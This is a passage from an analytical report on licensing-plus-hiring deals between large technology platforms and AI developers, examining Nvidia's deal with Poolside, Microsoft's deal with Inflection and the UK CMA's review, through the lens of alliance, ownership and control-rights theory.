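Snyder (2026), in *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement*, gives a reason to doubt that the Biden administration's merger policy explains these deals. The agencies revised their guidelines in 2023 to allow a more aggressive approach to technology mergers, but Snyder found that they filed no section 7 case to block any of the 41 transactions begun by five major technology companies. The threat of a lawsuit could still have deterred some deals. But the largest licensing-plus-hiring deals, including Groq and Poolside, came after Biden had left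 office, so his administration's policy cannot be the whole explanation.

The claim that restrictions would hurt workers is also uncertain. Caminade and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke in which people value more than pay when they work at a start-up, such as its culture or mission. A large company that recruits them individually must offer enough to make up for losing this. If it takes over the start-up instead, they can no longer choose to stay in their old jobs, so the company may be able to pay them less.

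Whether staff are underpaid depends on what other jobs they can get. Leading AI researchers have many offers, so they are unlikely to be underpaid. The risk may be greater for less sought-after colleagues, who might see little reason to stay at a developer that has lost its founders.

Investors do not always do well from these deals either. According to a press report that Caminade and her co-authors cite, investors in Prompt AI did not recover all their money after Apple's 2025 deal with the company.

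### Nvidia and Poolside

Poolside is the strongest example for the view that the developer stays independent. Eiso Kant and Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, founded the company in 2023 to build coding AI, mainly for governments and defence companies. Nvidia is paying $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, the software system that Poolside used to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 employees who had worked on Laguna, Poolside's open model. It signed the deal while the Justice Department was looking into its earlier deal with Groq.

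Nvidia's separate $1 billion investment values Poolside at $12 billion before the new money. If Nvidia received ordinary new shares, the investment bought it about 7.7% of the company, on top of whatever it already held as an earlier investor. No report mentions a board seat. Poolside told investors in a letter that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", according to TNW.

Who stayed is unusual. Latent Space's *Poolside gets 12b reverse* points out that in earlier deals the executives usually left and other employees kept the remaining company, whereas at Poolside the founders stayed and the technical staff received the offers. Kant had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, himself included, had worked on the model. The 109 offers therefore probably went to nearly all of Poolside's technical staff. They will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own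 family of open models, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.*

Nvidia used a similar structure with the hardware company Enfabrica, for more than $900 million, before its deal with Groq. It chooses to buy other companies outright. PYMNTS cites reports that it acquired the software start-up Kumo AI for $400 million.

Accounts conflict on who receives the $6 billion. TNW, citing the letter, reports that Poolside will distribute it to investors. Asianet Newsable relays a Bloomberg report that current investors will receive a payout from Nvidia's money. But a summary of a French article, published by the sales service Autobound (2026), says the departing employees will share about $6 billion and the founders will receive about $1 billion. That version is probably wrong, because it also gives the company's $12 billion valuation as the value of the deal, and its $1 billion for the founders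 matches the sum that Nvidia is investing in Poolside. Employees who own Poolside shares may still get part of the payout, but no breakdown is public.

It is also unclear what the $12 billion valuation covers. If it includes the licence fee that Poolside plans to pay out, the parties valued the rest of the business at about $6 billion.

### How Poolside lost its cluster

In October 2025 Poolside seemed to have the chips it needed. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out computing power, announced that it would supply Poolside with a cluster of more than 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. CoreWeave also planned to become the main tenant of Horizon, a two-gigawatt data centre campus that Poolside was developing in Texas. Kant said in the announcement that this supply allowed Poolside to train models with trillions of parameters.

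Poolside still had to pay for it. Two weeks later, Çıtak (2025), in *Nvidia may pour $1 billion into Poolside*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was raising $2 billion and had commitments for more than half of it. Nvidia would invest $500 million, increasing its total to as much as $1 billion if Poolside raised the rest.

The letter attributes the loss of the cluster to the missed six-week deadline for raising that money, and describes the loss as part of a race in which "capital requirements went vertical".

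The Financial Times' earlier report, *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* (April 2026), is less flattering. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Poolside could not bring the first chips online by CoreWeave's deadline, and that the two companies then ended their contract. They also said potential investors doubted that Poolside could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CoreWeave said only that the companies had chosen different paths. The letter describes a missed deadline, while the newspaper's sources describe unconvinced investors, but the two accounts are compatible, since a company without the money could hardly have the chips running on time.

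Poolside also talked to Google about reviving the Texas project, but one person familiar with Google's position said those talks were no longer active. By then Poolside had split off its data centre business as Poolside Infrastructure Company, which is still building in Texas and hired a chief financial officer in the week of the Nvidia deal.

The founders wrote in August that they were "not ready to share the updated vision", and no new plan appears to have become public since. The letter does suggest a direction. It predicts that open models will make human-level ability cheap, so that coding and accounting become low-margin work, and that the lasting value will lie in scientific problems that need real-world experiments. Kant, Warner and the chief operating officer, Margarida Garcia, will concentrate on separate research projects, according to *Inc.*

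### How much independence was left to lose

Poolside's history supports another argument that the developer stays independent. Competition authorities judge a merger against what would probably have happened without it (the counterfactual). A developer that could not afford to train its next model would have lost that ability anyway, so the deal did not cause the loss.

The British regulator used similar reasoning about Inflection. Caminade and colleagues note its finding that the company was unlikely to become a significant competitor alone, because its chatbot had stopped gaining users and it had limited ability to raise the capital it needed. They also cite Android, which had fewer than ten employees and was close to shutting down when Google bought it. The purchase shows that a large company can rescue a struggling product, but Android's makers gave up their independence in exchange.

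For Poolside, the argument is strong when it comes to the largest models. The company had lost its cluster and concluded that it would have too little computing power to compete by 2027.

However, the developer still had control over other decisions that it could lose. The Financial Times reported in April that the founders were betting on a profitable market for second-tier models. They later released Laguna, and until August they had a team that could improve it, build smaller models or adapt them for particular customers. They could do all this without being a leading developer.

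The licence fee is also three times the $2 billion that Poolside had failed to raise, yet the company plans to pay all of it out. According to the letter, money alone would not have been enough because capital, data centre space and contracted computing power are all scarce. Investors may also have insisted on being paid. The public terms don't show whether Nvidia had any say in the decision to pay out the fee. Whatever the reason, a lack of money better explains why Poolside needed a deal than why it gave up training large models afterwards.

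Nvidia was also involved in the shortage, as the maker of the chips Poolside wanted and the main prospective investor in the round that failed. No report suggests that Nvidia withheld money to get a better deal later. But when a platform is also a developer's supplier and potential funder, what would have happened without the deal depends partly on the platform's decisions.

### Rights without the means

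Nothing reported about the deal stops Poolside from training another model. It still owns the Model Factory, and Nvidia's $1 billion is twice what it raised in 2024. But it lacks people who know how to run the system. It could recruit new ones, and where California law applies it could try to hire its old engineers back from Nvidia, though it would have to outbid one of the world's richest companies.

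As with Groq's technology, the right to license the Model Factory to others is probably worth less without the team that built it.

The same gap affects Laguna's safety. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in the model, Poolside has the right to release a corrected version but may have few people able to make one. Nvidia will employ most of the people with that ability, and no reported term requires it to lend them to Poolside.

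*Inc.* reports that the founders told shareholders the deal would help prevent a small group of companies from controlling the development of artificial general intelligence, and would keep that work open. Poolside could once pursue that aim by releasing its own models. The aim now depends largely on what Nvidia chooses to release, and none of the deal's public terms give Poolside a say in that choice.

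## The case that the deal is neither an alliance nor an acquisition

A third view is that the deal is neither an alliance nor an acquisition. This view takes into account both the staff Nvidia is hiring, which suggests that it now controls Poolside, and the assets Poolside still owns, which suggest that Poolside is independent.

Hutchinson describes a company as a combination of its assets, its people and its legal structure. An acquisition transfers all three, while an alliance mostly leaves them in place. A licensing-plus-hiring deal moves the people and lets the platform use the assets, but leaves the legal structure behind. On this view, the platform may control some decisions and the remaining company others, so nobody can say in general who controls the developer.

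Management researchers have studied how companies choose between alliances and acquisitions, and economists have a theory of what ownership adds to a contract. Most of this work predates deals that combine licensing with hiring, so applying it to them requires some inference.

### Choosing between an alliance and an acquisition

Dyer, Kale and Singh (2004), in *When to Ally & When to Acquire*, assume that alliances and acquisitions are alternatives, so a company that chooses one usually rules out the other. Only 14% of the 200 US companies they surveyed had considered an alliance before their latest acquisition. They set out six factors that should guide the choice. They also distinguish purely contractual alliances from equity alliances, in which one partner buys shares in the other.

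The more closely two companies must work together, the stronger the case for a purchase. An airline and a hotel chain that share a frequent-flyer scheme can run their businesses separately, so a contract is enough. A biotechnology company that discovers a drug and hands it to a pharmaceutical company to get it approved needs a smoother handover, so Dyer and colleagues recommend an equity alliance. Exxon and Mobil had to combine nearly everything they did, from exploration to marketing, so they merged. A platform's relationship with an AI developer could resemble any of these. A cloud company that only sells a developer's finished model needs little more than a contract. If the two keep redesigning chips, models and products to suit each other, the need for close coordination favours an acquisition.

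The advice changes when most of the value lies in people. A buyer can easily value a factory and put it to use, but the employees of an acquired company often feel they have lost their freedom, and many leave. In 1999 Intel paid $1.6 billion for DSP Communications, which made chips for wireless handsets. It lost most of the company's key people and its biggest wireless customer, and by 2003 it had written off $600 million. Dyer and colleagues think Intel should have started with a minority stake. An AI developer depends at least as heavily on a small group of specialists, which is a reason to choose an equity alliance.

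Overlap between the companies favours a purchase, because an owner can close duplicate departments. Hewlett-Packard and Compaq expected to save $2 billion in a year this way. A platform with its own models and chatbot overlaps heavily with most developers. But in a licensing-plus-hiring deal, the platform can leave the duplicate parts with the remaining company, so overlap is a weaker reason to buy than it was for Hewlett-Packard.

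An alliance suits an uncertain investment because it limits what a partner can lose. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought 20% of ImClone for $1 billion in 2001. Three months later, the US regulator declined to review ImClone's cancer drug. Dyer and colleagues put Bristol-Myers Squibb's loss at $650 million and estimate that it would have lost $3.5 billion if it had bought the whole company. AI developers are uncertain investments too, since nobody knows which models will still be competitive in a year. But a platform that pays its whole licence fee at the start loses much of this protection, because it commits the money before it can see whether the technology works.

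Competition for a partner is a reason to buy it rather than form an alliance. Pfizer had marketed Warner-Lambert's cholesterol drug Lipitor under a contract since 1996. When another company announced a merger with Warner-Lambert in 1999, Pfizer made a counteroffer the next day and eventually bought Warner-Lambert for $100 billion. Platforms also compete for AI developers. Google hired Windsurf's leaders soon after OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of the company fell through.

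The last factor is a company's skill at managing alliances and acquisitions. Dyer and colleagues warn that companies tend to repeat the type of deal they have practised, even when it does not suit the case. They admire the networking company Cisco, which put one executive in charge of both types. Cisco made 36 acquisitions and more than 100 alliances in ten years, and about a quarter of the acquisitions began as small investments. It took 12 to 18 months to build trust with a partner and decide whether the two could work together, longer than a leading AI model stays current.

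For a typical developer, the factors conflict. Rivalry and close joint work favour an acquisition, while uncertainty and the risk of staff leaving favour an alliance. Dyer and colleagues tell managers to weigh the factors by their importance in the industry. When uncertainty is very high, they suggest an alliance with the option to buy a majority later, even if other bidders are interested. That would work badly for a developer whose value is its staff, because owning shares in the developer does not let a platform stop a rival from hiring the developer's researchers.

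A licensing-plus-hiring deal avoids part of the conflict. The platform brings in the team before a rival can, as in an acquisition, but it gets only people who chose to come. This reduces the problem Intel had but doesn't remove it, because the people it hires can still leave.

### The age of the technology

*Ally or Acquire*, by Edward Roberts and Kathy Wenyun Liu in MIT Sloan Management Review, relates the choice between alliance and acquisition to how far a technology has developed. In the early, "fluid" phase, several designs compete. Developers should license their technology widely so that others adopt it, while established companies buy start-ups or take minority stakes in them. In the transitional phase, one design becomes dominant, and acquisitions increase as larger companies fill gaps in their technology. In the mature phase, products become alike and margins fall, so companies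 share research costs through alliances or buy competitors. Eventually a new technology displaces the old one and the cycle starts again. Companies that relied on the old technology use alliances, small investments and acquisitions to catch up.

AI developers are hard to place in this sequence. Their models go out of date within months, as products do in the fluid phase. But there are also signs of maturity: training costs keep newcomers out, and Poolside expects coding to become a low-margin business. The sequence could be used to justify almost any type of deal, depending on the phase chosen.

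Roberts and Liu's main case, Microsoft's early history, is more instructive. In 1980 Microsoft agreed to develop the operating system for IBM's first personal computer. It kept the right to license the system to others and signed up 50 hardware makers in the system's first 16 months on the market. A small developer can therefore do very well from a non-exclusive licence with a much larger company. But Microsoft also kept its programmers, so it could write the next version itself. Inflection kept a similar right to license its models but lost nearly everyone who could improve them.

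Roberts and Liu said that their model needed more evidence. In a follow-up paper (Roberts and Liu, 2003), they compared the model with the histories of Compaq and Cisco and found that the two companies matched it to varying degrees.

### Speed and dependence

Research on AI companies themselves is thinner. In *The uncomfortable truths about reverse*, an essay that deliberately takes the platforms' point of view, Ketkar argues that platforms see AI as a race that the first company to reach human-level AI could win outright. That belief would explain why they value speed so highly and will pay almost any price for a team.

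In Ketkar's account, the deals of 2024 were mostly a fallback. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were starting to struggle, and Google had considered buying Character.AI outright. Platforms then began to choose this kind of deal for its advantages. Smaller companies also adopted parts of it. In August 2025 Anthropic hired most of the team at Humanloop, which made software for managing prompts, without acquiring its assets. This history is plausible, but Ketkar infers the platforms' motives from press coverage and offers no internal documents.

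One of Ketkar's examples shows a drawback of the equity alliance that Dyer and colleagues recommend. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, OpenAI and Google ended their contracts with the company. Once one platform owns a large share of a developer, the developer may lose its other platform customers. A platform that takes a non-exclusive licence and no shares gives its rivals less reason to leave, although they may still leave if the developer's team has gone.

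Gupta, Urmetzer and Ansari reviewed 74 papers for *Big-tech strategic partnerships in artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Navigating AI partnerships between big and small tech firms* (2025), they found that large technology companies form AI partnerships to obtain data, secure talent, share costs, enter markets and improve their reputations. Smaller partners often come to depend on the larger company's infrastructure and sales channels. They may also share more data than they would like, and the larger company can later become a competitor.

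These findings come from a review of other studies and concern partnerships in which both companies keep working together. After a licensing-plus-hiring deal, the smaller company may hardly need the platform. Nothing public suggests that Adept's last few employees relied on Amazon's cooperation. Groq is closer to the pattern Gupta and her co-authors describe, since it is installing Nvidia systems. A more common problem for the remaining company is that the platform no longer depends on it, and the economic theory of ownership explains why that matters.

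### What ownership adds to a contract

No contract can cover everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, therefore distinguish the specific rights a contract grants from residual control rights, which cover everything it leaves open. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book then sells unexpectedly well. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

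The two companies can still negotiate once they know that the book is selling, and Grossman and Hart assume that they always reach the most valuable outcome. Ownership affects how they divide the proceeds. Assuming that they share the gain equally, each side receives:

*its payoff if talks fail + ½ × (their total if they agree − their total if talks fail)*

The printer gets more if it owns the press, because it can then refuse to print. Ownership also affects how hard each side works before the talks. When deciding how much effort to put into the relationship, a manager gives half the weight to what that effort would be worth if the talks failed, even though they never fail, so the manager may invest too much or too little.

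Changing the owner affects these incentives because it changes what happens if talks fail. Grossman and Hart conclude that one company should own both businesses if the open decisions matter a great deal to it and hardly at all to the other. If each company's decisions mainly affect itself, they should stay separate. Grossman and Hart also point out that an owner cannot credibly promise to interfere in a subsidiary only when interference would help, since residual rights by definition cover situations that nobody described in advance. The subsidiary's managers may put in less effort as a result.

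Contracts are especially incomplete when technology changes fast. Elfenbein and Lerner's *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999* analysed more than 100 alliances from the early commercial internet as incomplete contracts, because the partners could not foresee what would happen and found contracts costly to write and enforce. An AI licence signed today may have to cover products, chips and dangers that do not exist yet.

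A licensing-plus-hiring deal divides the residual rights by generation of model. The remaining company owns the existing models, so it decides on any use that the licence does not grant. The platform will normally own what the hired team makes next, and it decides whatever the team's employment contracts leave open. At first each side controls something valuable, but as the old models go out of date, more of the important decisions concern models that only the platform owns.

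### From control over assets to control over people

Nobody can own the hired researchers. *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991), a paper by the economist John Moore, starts from the fact that people cannot sell their knowledge and skill as they would sell a machine. Companies influence researchers through the things they need for their work.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. A company's owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole company. Workers who need the asset therefore have a reason to please its owner.

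They illustrate this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a rich customer values at 240, but the skill is useful only on that yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the 100 spent, so learning the cuisine is not worthwhile. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, because other skippers are available. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine. The skipper, who no longer controls anything the others need, gets nothing from the chef's new skill.

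In AI, the yacht corresponds to the chips, data and code that researchers need. A platform that owns large data centres can influence researchers by deciding who may use them. *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, by the economist Bengt Holmström, criticises Hart and Moore's model because, taken literally, it explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Holmström answers that whoever controls physical assets also controls the contracts for using them. On that account, a platform's power over a hired team includes setting the terms on which everyone uses its chips.

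Hart and Moore argue that assets which are useless apart, such as the hull and galley of a yacht, should have the same owner. Software is different because its owner can license a copy and keep the original, so a platform can combine a developer's code with its own chips without owning the code. This weakens the case for buying the company, although the remaining company keeps the right to exclude others from the code.

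Hart and Moore also separate control from a share of the profits. One company can acquire part of another's profits by contract, and needs to buy the other company only if it wants control over that company's assets. A minority stake such as Nvidia's in Poolside may therefore be mainly a financial investment, unless it comes with special rights.

### A worked example

Invented figures show how a developer's position can change. Suppose a platform and a developer earn 100 in an alliance. Without it, the platform would earn 20 and the developer 30, so the alliance creates a gain of 50. If they share the gain equally, each gets 25 more than it would alone, which gives the platform 45 and the developer 55.

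Suppose instead the platform takes a permanent, non-exclusive licence and hires the team. With the licensed technology and the platform's chips, the platform and the team earn 220 together. If they parted, the platform would earn 20 and the team 40 elsewhere. They therefore gain 160 by working together, and splitting that gain equally gives the platform a total of 100 and the team 120. The remaining company earns 10 on its own.

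The platform does better than in the alliance if the licence costs it less than 55, because it then keeps more than 45 of its 100. The remaining company needs a fee of at least 45 to match the 55 it would have earned in the alliance. Any fee between 45 and 55 therefore suits both. At a fee of 50, the platform ends up with 50, the company with 60 and the team with 120.

The company can bargain before it signs because the platform needs the licence. Afterwards, the platform and the team can earn their 220 whether or not the company cooperates. The platform no longer needs the company's consent, so the company, like the skipper who does not own the yacht, cannot influence what the platform builds or releases by threatening to refuse.

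This would change if the platform had to renew the licence and, without it, the platform and the team could earn no more together than apart. All three would then have to agree, and an equal split of the gain of 160 would leave the company with about 63, the team with 93 and the platform with 73. The company would also keep some influence, because it could make its consent depend on how the platform used the technology. How long the licence lasts and whether it covers later versions may therefore matter more for control than the size of the fee.

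The example depends on its assumptions. If the platform and the team earned less than 200 together, no fee would suit both companies unless the team gave up part of its share. The team gets such a large share because the platform needs the team, which has good offers elsewhere. If those offers were weaker, the team would get less and the platform could afford a higher fee.

Actual payments to investors show a similar imbalance, although nobody can say what the same companies would have earned in an alliance. According to figures Hutchinson cites, Inflection's earlier investors received 1.5 times what they invested and its later investors 1.1 times. Adept's investors only got their money back.

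Investors did better in the older acquihires. Hutchinson explains this using work by the legal scholars John Coyle and Gregg Polsky, who found that founders gained prestige from "selling" a start-up and wanted to treat their investors fairly. The tax rules also helped, since engineers could count part of their reward as a capital gain. A licence fee partly continues the custom of treating investors fairly.

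### The right to decide and the power to decide

The theory so far concerns who has the right to decide. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call this formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, the effective power over a decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. The superior picks the project if she learns enough, and otherwise usually follows the subordinate's advice if their interests are reasonably close. When she follows that advice, the subordinate has real authority, although she could still overrule him.

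A licensing-plus-hiring deal can separate formal authority from real authority in both companies. If the remaining company lacks the staff to use its rights, it has formal authority without real authority. The platform's executives have formal authority over the hired team but may depend on its judgement about what a new model can do and whether it is safe to release. How far they follow that judgement depends on what else they know and on how closely their aims match the team's.

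A 1978 alliance shows how far formal and real authority can diverge. ALZA, an American drug-delivery company, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued it on harsh terms. Lerner and Merges (1998), in material for *The Control of Technology Alliances*, report that Ciba-Geigy received 80% of the votes, eight of the eleven board seats and a dominant position on the committee that approved research. It could also block ALZA's other alliances. Yet ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored their instructions. The two companies ended the alliance in 1981.

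The case shows that even near-total legal control may not be enough to direct skilled researchers. It also suggests why a platform might prefer to employ them. Ciba-Geigy had to work through ALZA's management, whereas Microsoft can assign projects directly to the people it hired from Inflection. Employment does not guarantee that they will follow the intent of their instructions, but it removes a layer of managers with their own loyalties.

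### Who gets control in technology alliances

Lerner and Merges also compared 25 control rights across many biotechnology alliance contracts, including the rights to manage clinical trials, manufacture a drug, market it or shelve the project. An earlier version, *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, reports a sample of 200 contracts. Usually, a larger company paid the biotechnology company to do the research.

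Lerner and Merges were testing another argument by Aghion and Tirole, who predicted that control would go to whichever side could use it to create the most value, as long as the research company had enough money. The results partly supported this prediction. Research companies with more money kept more of the rights, and this held when Lerner and Merges allowed for the year of the contract, earlier dealings between the partners and the type of product.

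Two of their other cases illustrate this. Repligen was in reasonable financial health when it allied with Eli Lilly in 1992 to develop a treatment for inflammation after heart attacks. Repligen kept most of the control over developing the main drug and over manufacturing, which it knew well, while Lilly controlled marketing. ImmuLogic, which worked on allergy drugs, feared that a large partner would drag out negotiations until its money ran low, so it sold shares to the public in May 1991, before negotiating an alliance. It later won an equal role in planning the American marketing of its drugs.

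Poolside also tried and failed to raise money first. The biotechnology evidence suggests that a developer in that position tends to give up more control than a well-funded one. It does not show how much Poolside gave up, because the contract is secret and drug alliances seldom involve moving nearly all the technical staff.

Contrary to the theory, research companies gave away more control over early-stage projects, for which contracts should be hardest to write and the researchers' own judgement most valuable. Lerner and Merges suggest that companies with early projects may have been poorer. They also counted rights without ranking them, so the right to shelve a project counted the same as much less important rights.

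Their most useful finding for the third view is that few pairs of rights consistently appeared together. The 25 rights form 300 possible pairs, and in only 10 of these pairs each right appeared in at least two-thirds of the contracts that contained the other. Companies bargained over manufacturing, marketing and research separately instead of handing over control as a single package, and gave each to a different side if that suited them.

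If AI contracts work the same way, a list of who holds each right will be more informative than a verdict on who has control. But in a biotechnology alliance, the companies still need each other, so each right remains useful in later bargaining. After a platform licenses a developer's models and hires its staff, the remaining company may hold many rights that no longer affect anything the platform does. The third view therefore has to consider which rights still matter as well as how many each side holds.

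### The questions that divide the three views

Four questions separate the three views, and the answers may differ from one deal to the next.

- Which rights move to the platform? A permanent licence that covers future versions, or a ban on serving the platform's rivals, would support the view that control has passed. A licence limited to existing models would support the independence view, especially if the platform has no votes or vetoes. The third view expects a mixture.
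- What can the remaining company do with the rights it keeps? Those who see it as independent emphasise that its board can still hire, raise money and license its technology. Those who think that control has passed reply that these rights mean little without researchers and chips. On the third view, a company might be unable to train a new model but still able to change or withdraw an old one.
- What can the hired team do inside the platform? If executives can overrule it on research and release, the platform has real as well as formal control. If they depend on its judgement, some of the developer's old influence has moved with the staff and belongs to neither company's shareholders.
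- Who answers for safety? If control has passed, the platform should answer for the models, and if the developer is independent, the remaining company should. The third view makes each company responsible for the decisions it can take. That leaves a possible gap when one company owns a model and the people who understand its dangers work for the other.

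## What Microsoft obtained from Inflection

Microsoft's deal with Inflection provides the best evidence of which rights move to the platform, because the CMA could demand papers from both companies. It read their contracts and internal documents, and a transcript of the meeting where Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, told the staff about the deal. The CMA made its decision on 4 September 2024 and published the full text on 24 October (CMA case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

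The CMA removed the prices, the number of people who moved and most terms of the licence and the loan from the published text. It also closed the case at phase 1, the first of two possible stages in a British merger review. At that stage it only has to believe that a merger has or may have taken place, so its findings about what Microsoft took over are less firm than those of a full investigation.

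### The job offers and the waiver

Microsoft offered jobs to nearly all of Inflection's staff, which The Information put at 70 people. Suleyman and another co-founder, Karén Simonyan, took senior posts in Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft also made an offer to someone Inflection had recruited who had not yet started work there.

Microsoft told the CMA that its hiring of Inflection staff was ordinary recruitment. Each employee chose to resign and sign a new contract. No offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, so Microsoft could not know how many people would come, and some stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.

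The order of events weakens that argument. Microsoft made the job offers and the other contracts conditional on the waiver from Inflection and its shareholders. The CMA also cites a letter of intent from 1 March 2024, 18 days before the announcement, in which both companies made a commitment intended to retain the team. Inflection had helped to arrange its employees' departure, although they were free to refuse the offers.

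The CMA redacted that commitment, along with a further promise Inflection made in the waiver and some conditions attached to the offers. The missing text might be routine, or it might equally matter a great deal for control. A promise not to rehire the team, for example, would make it harder for Inflection to rebuild.

### A licence frozen at signing

Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $33 million for the waiver. The companies confirmed both sums for Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. The article describes the licence as a non-exclusive right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for several years. The CMA describes a broader licence that covers all of Inflection's existing intellectual property relevant to developing AI models and chatbots. Both descriptions can be correct if selling access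 is one of several permitted uses.

Microsoft gave the CMA a more defensive reason for the licence: without it, the former Inflection employees might infringe their old employer's rights by using what they knew. In *This is Expensive Coffee*, Siegler quotes a Microsoft source who similarly told The Information that the licence would protect Microsoft from lawsuits by Inflection's investors even if it never used the software. This supports Hutchinson's inference about why platforms pay such fees. But Microsoft had an interest in presenting the licence as legal protection, because that made the deal look less like the purchase of a business.

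The licence covers only technology that existed at the date of the agreement, including the technology behind Pi and Inflection 2.5, the company's latest model at the time. No published term gives Microsoft rights to anything Inflection developed later, such as a new model, a better safeguard or a fix for a flaw in Inflection 2.5. The published terms also don't give Inflection a right to what its former staff build at Microsoft.

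This limit probably does Microsoft little harm, because Microsoft hired the team that could develop the technology further. The limit matters more to Inflection, which can withhold its later work from Microsoft or charge separately for it, but only if it has people who can do that work.

The published description of the licence ends partway through its list of rights, so Microsoft may have others. It is unclear whether Microsoft received the weights of Inflection 2.5. Selling access through Azure suggests that a copy runs on Microsoft's servers, but a cloud company can host a model without permission to retrain it.

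The length of the licence is uncertain too. Fast Company's description implies that the right to sell access will eventually end. If the other rights end with it, Microsoft will have to negotiate again for anything it still needs. That would give Inflection some of the bargaining power that a renewable licence gave the company in the worked example, though the technology would be several years old by then.

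### The loan, the transition team and the chips

Microsoft was already one of Inflection's lenders and shareholders. As part of the deal, it increased the amount Inflection could borrow and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money, according to the CMA. The Information, as quoted by Siegler, put the renegotiated credit line at $140 million and reported that Inflection could use part of it to pay for Microsoft's services. The larger loan could make Inflection more dependent on Microsoft, even with fewer restrictions on spending.

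That depends on how much other money Inflection had. An internal document seen by Fast Company showed that Inflection expected to spend $380 million buying back shares. If this came out of Microsoft's $653 million, Inflection would have had $273 million left before other costs.

The reported returns to investors would total far more than Microsoft paid. Investors had put $225 million into the first major funding round and $1.3 billion into the second, so returning 1.5 times the first amount and 1.1 times the second would take about $1.77 billion. Inflection could have covered some of this with unspent capital, and Siegler suspects that part of the original investment came as cloud credits rather than cash. Even so, the figures are too inconsistent to show whether Inflection needed Microsoft's loan.

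Inflection needed help from its former staff, and under a transition services agreement Microsoft assigned some of them to provide it with engineering and technical support for a limited time. The CMA redacted the length and scope of this support, but a footnote describes it as help reasonably necessary "to continue operating" something, which is also redacted. Inflection therefore had the right to run its business but relied, at least at first, on Microsoft's employees to do so. The agreement gave Inflection a contractual right to their time, which no reported term gives Poolside.

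Microsoft also obtained access to computing clusters, which are not in the published list of five elements. Before the deal, Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build a large cluster. According to Siegler, Suleyman had put its size at about 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the deal, Inflection was trying to shed computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Daily Maverick (2024).

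The CMA redacted the details of the clusters and Microsoft's reason for taking them. It considered the clusters part of the deal's overall effect but did not need them to conclude that Microsoft had acquired part of a business. Their loss matters more for Inflection's ability to train large models, which would require both new staff and new chips. Inflection may have been glad to give them up, since they were expensive and a smaller company had less use for them.

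### When a team counts as a business

The CMA could review the deal only if Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise" rather than what British law calls "bare assets". It applied a test from a 2015 Supreme Court case about the ferry company SeaFrance. The CMA first asks whether the buyer gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market. If so, it asks whether the extra benefit exists because the people and assets had already worked together in a business. It also looks for economic continuity, meaning the buyer carries on at least part of what the business did before.

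The CMA found that Microsoft had gained a team that already had projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. Hiring the same number of engineers from different companies would not have given Microsoft such a team. The CMA also compared Inflection's earlier plans with the team's work at Microsoft and concluded that the team was still developing consumer AI. It redacted nearly all of that comparison, so outsiders cannot check how closely the work matched the plans.

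Microsoft replied that the team now worked on Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, and that Inflection's business had not continued inside Microsoft. It said Inflection's consumer and corporate work were inseparable because Pi demonstrated the technology that business customers would pay for. Inflection also still owned Pi. Microsoft cited Inflection's August 2024 announcement of limits on messages from free users as further evidence that Pi would stay with Inflection.

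These points show that Microsoft did not take over the whole business, but the law requires only that it took over part of one. A team can keep developing consumer chatbots even if it switches to a different one. The CMA's conclusion is therefore reasonable on this point, though it depends heavily on evidence that is not public.

The CMA's calculation of market share is less convincing. Inflection's turnover was too low for a review, so the CMA could review the deal only if the two businesses together had at least 25% of UK supply. It measured visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, when Copilot and Pi each had no more than 5%. It reached a combined share of 60–70% by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. It also attributed Pi's visits to Microsoft, although neither Pi nor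 its users had moved there. The CMA reasoned that Pi's earlier share was the best available measure of the strength of the business Microsoft had acquired.

The decision is also a weaker precedent for hiring without a licence than it first appears. The CMA first wrote that the team and its know-how "may be sufficient" to form an enterprise, then a few paragraphs later that they "would be sufficient" and that the licence merely reinforced the conclusion. But when the CMA cited the case in its December 2025 guidance, it included the licensing arrangements in what had been sufficient. A licence alone would rarely pass the test, because under the guidance intellectual property is unlikely to count unless it has recently earned revenue or can be expected to do so without much further development.

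### Control over the work and control over the company

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained control of "at least part of the activities" of the old Inflection. The CMA took evidence from the remaining company as a third party. This supports the view that a platform can gain control over a developer's work without gaining control of the company.

But the CMA did not establish that the remaining company was free of Microsoft's influence. It published no analysis of that question, which it did not need to settle because it had already found another basis for reviewing the deal. Possible sources of influence include shares and the loan. Microsoft had invested in both funding rounds, but the size of its stake and whether it kept any shares after the payout are not public.

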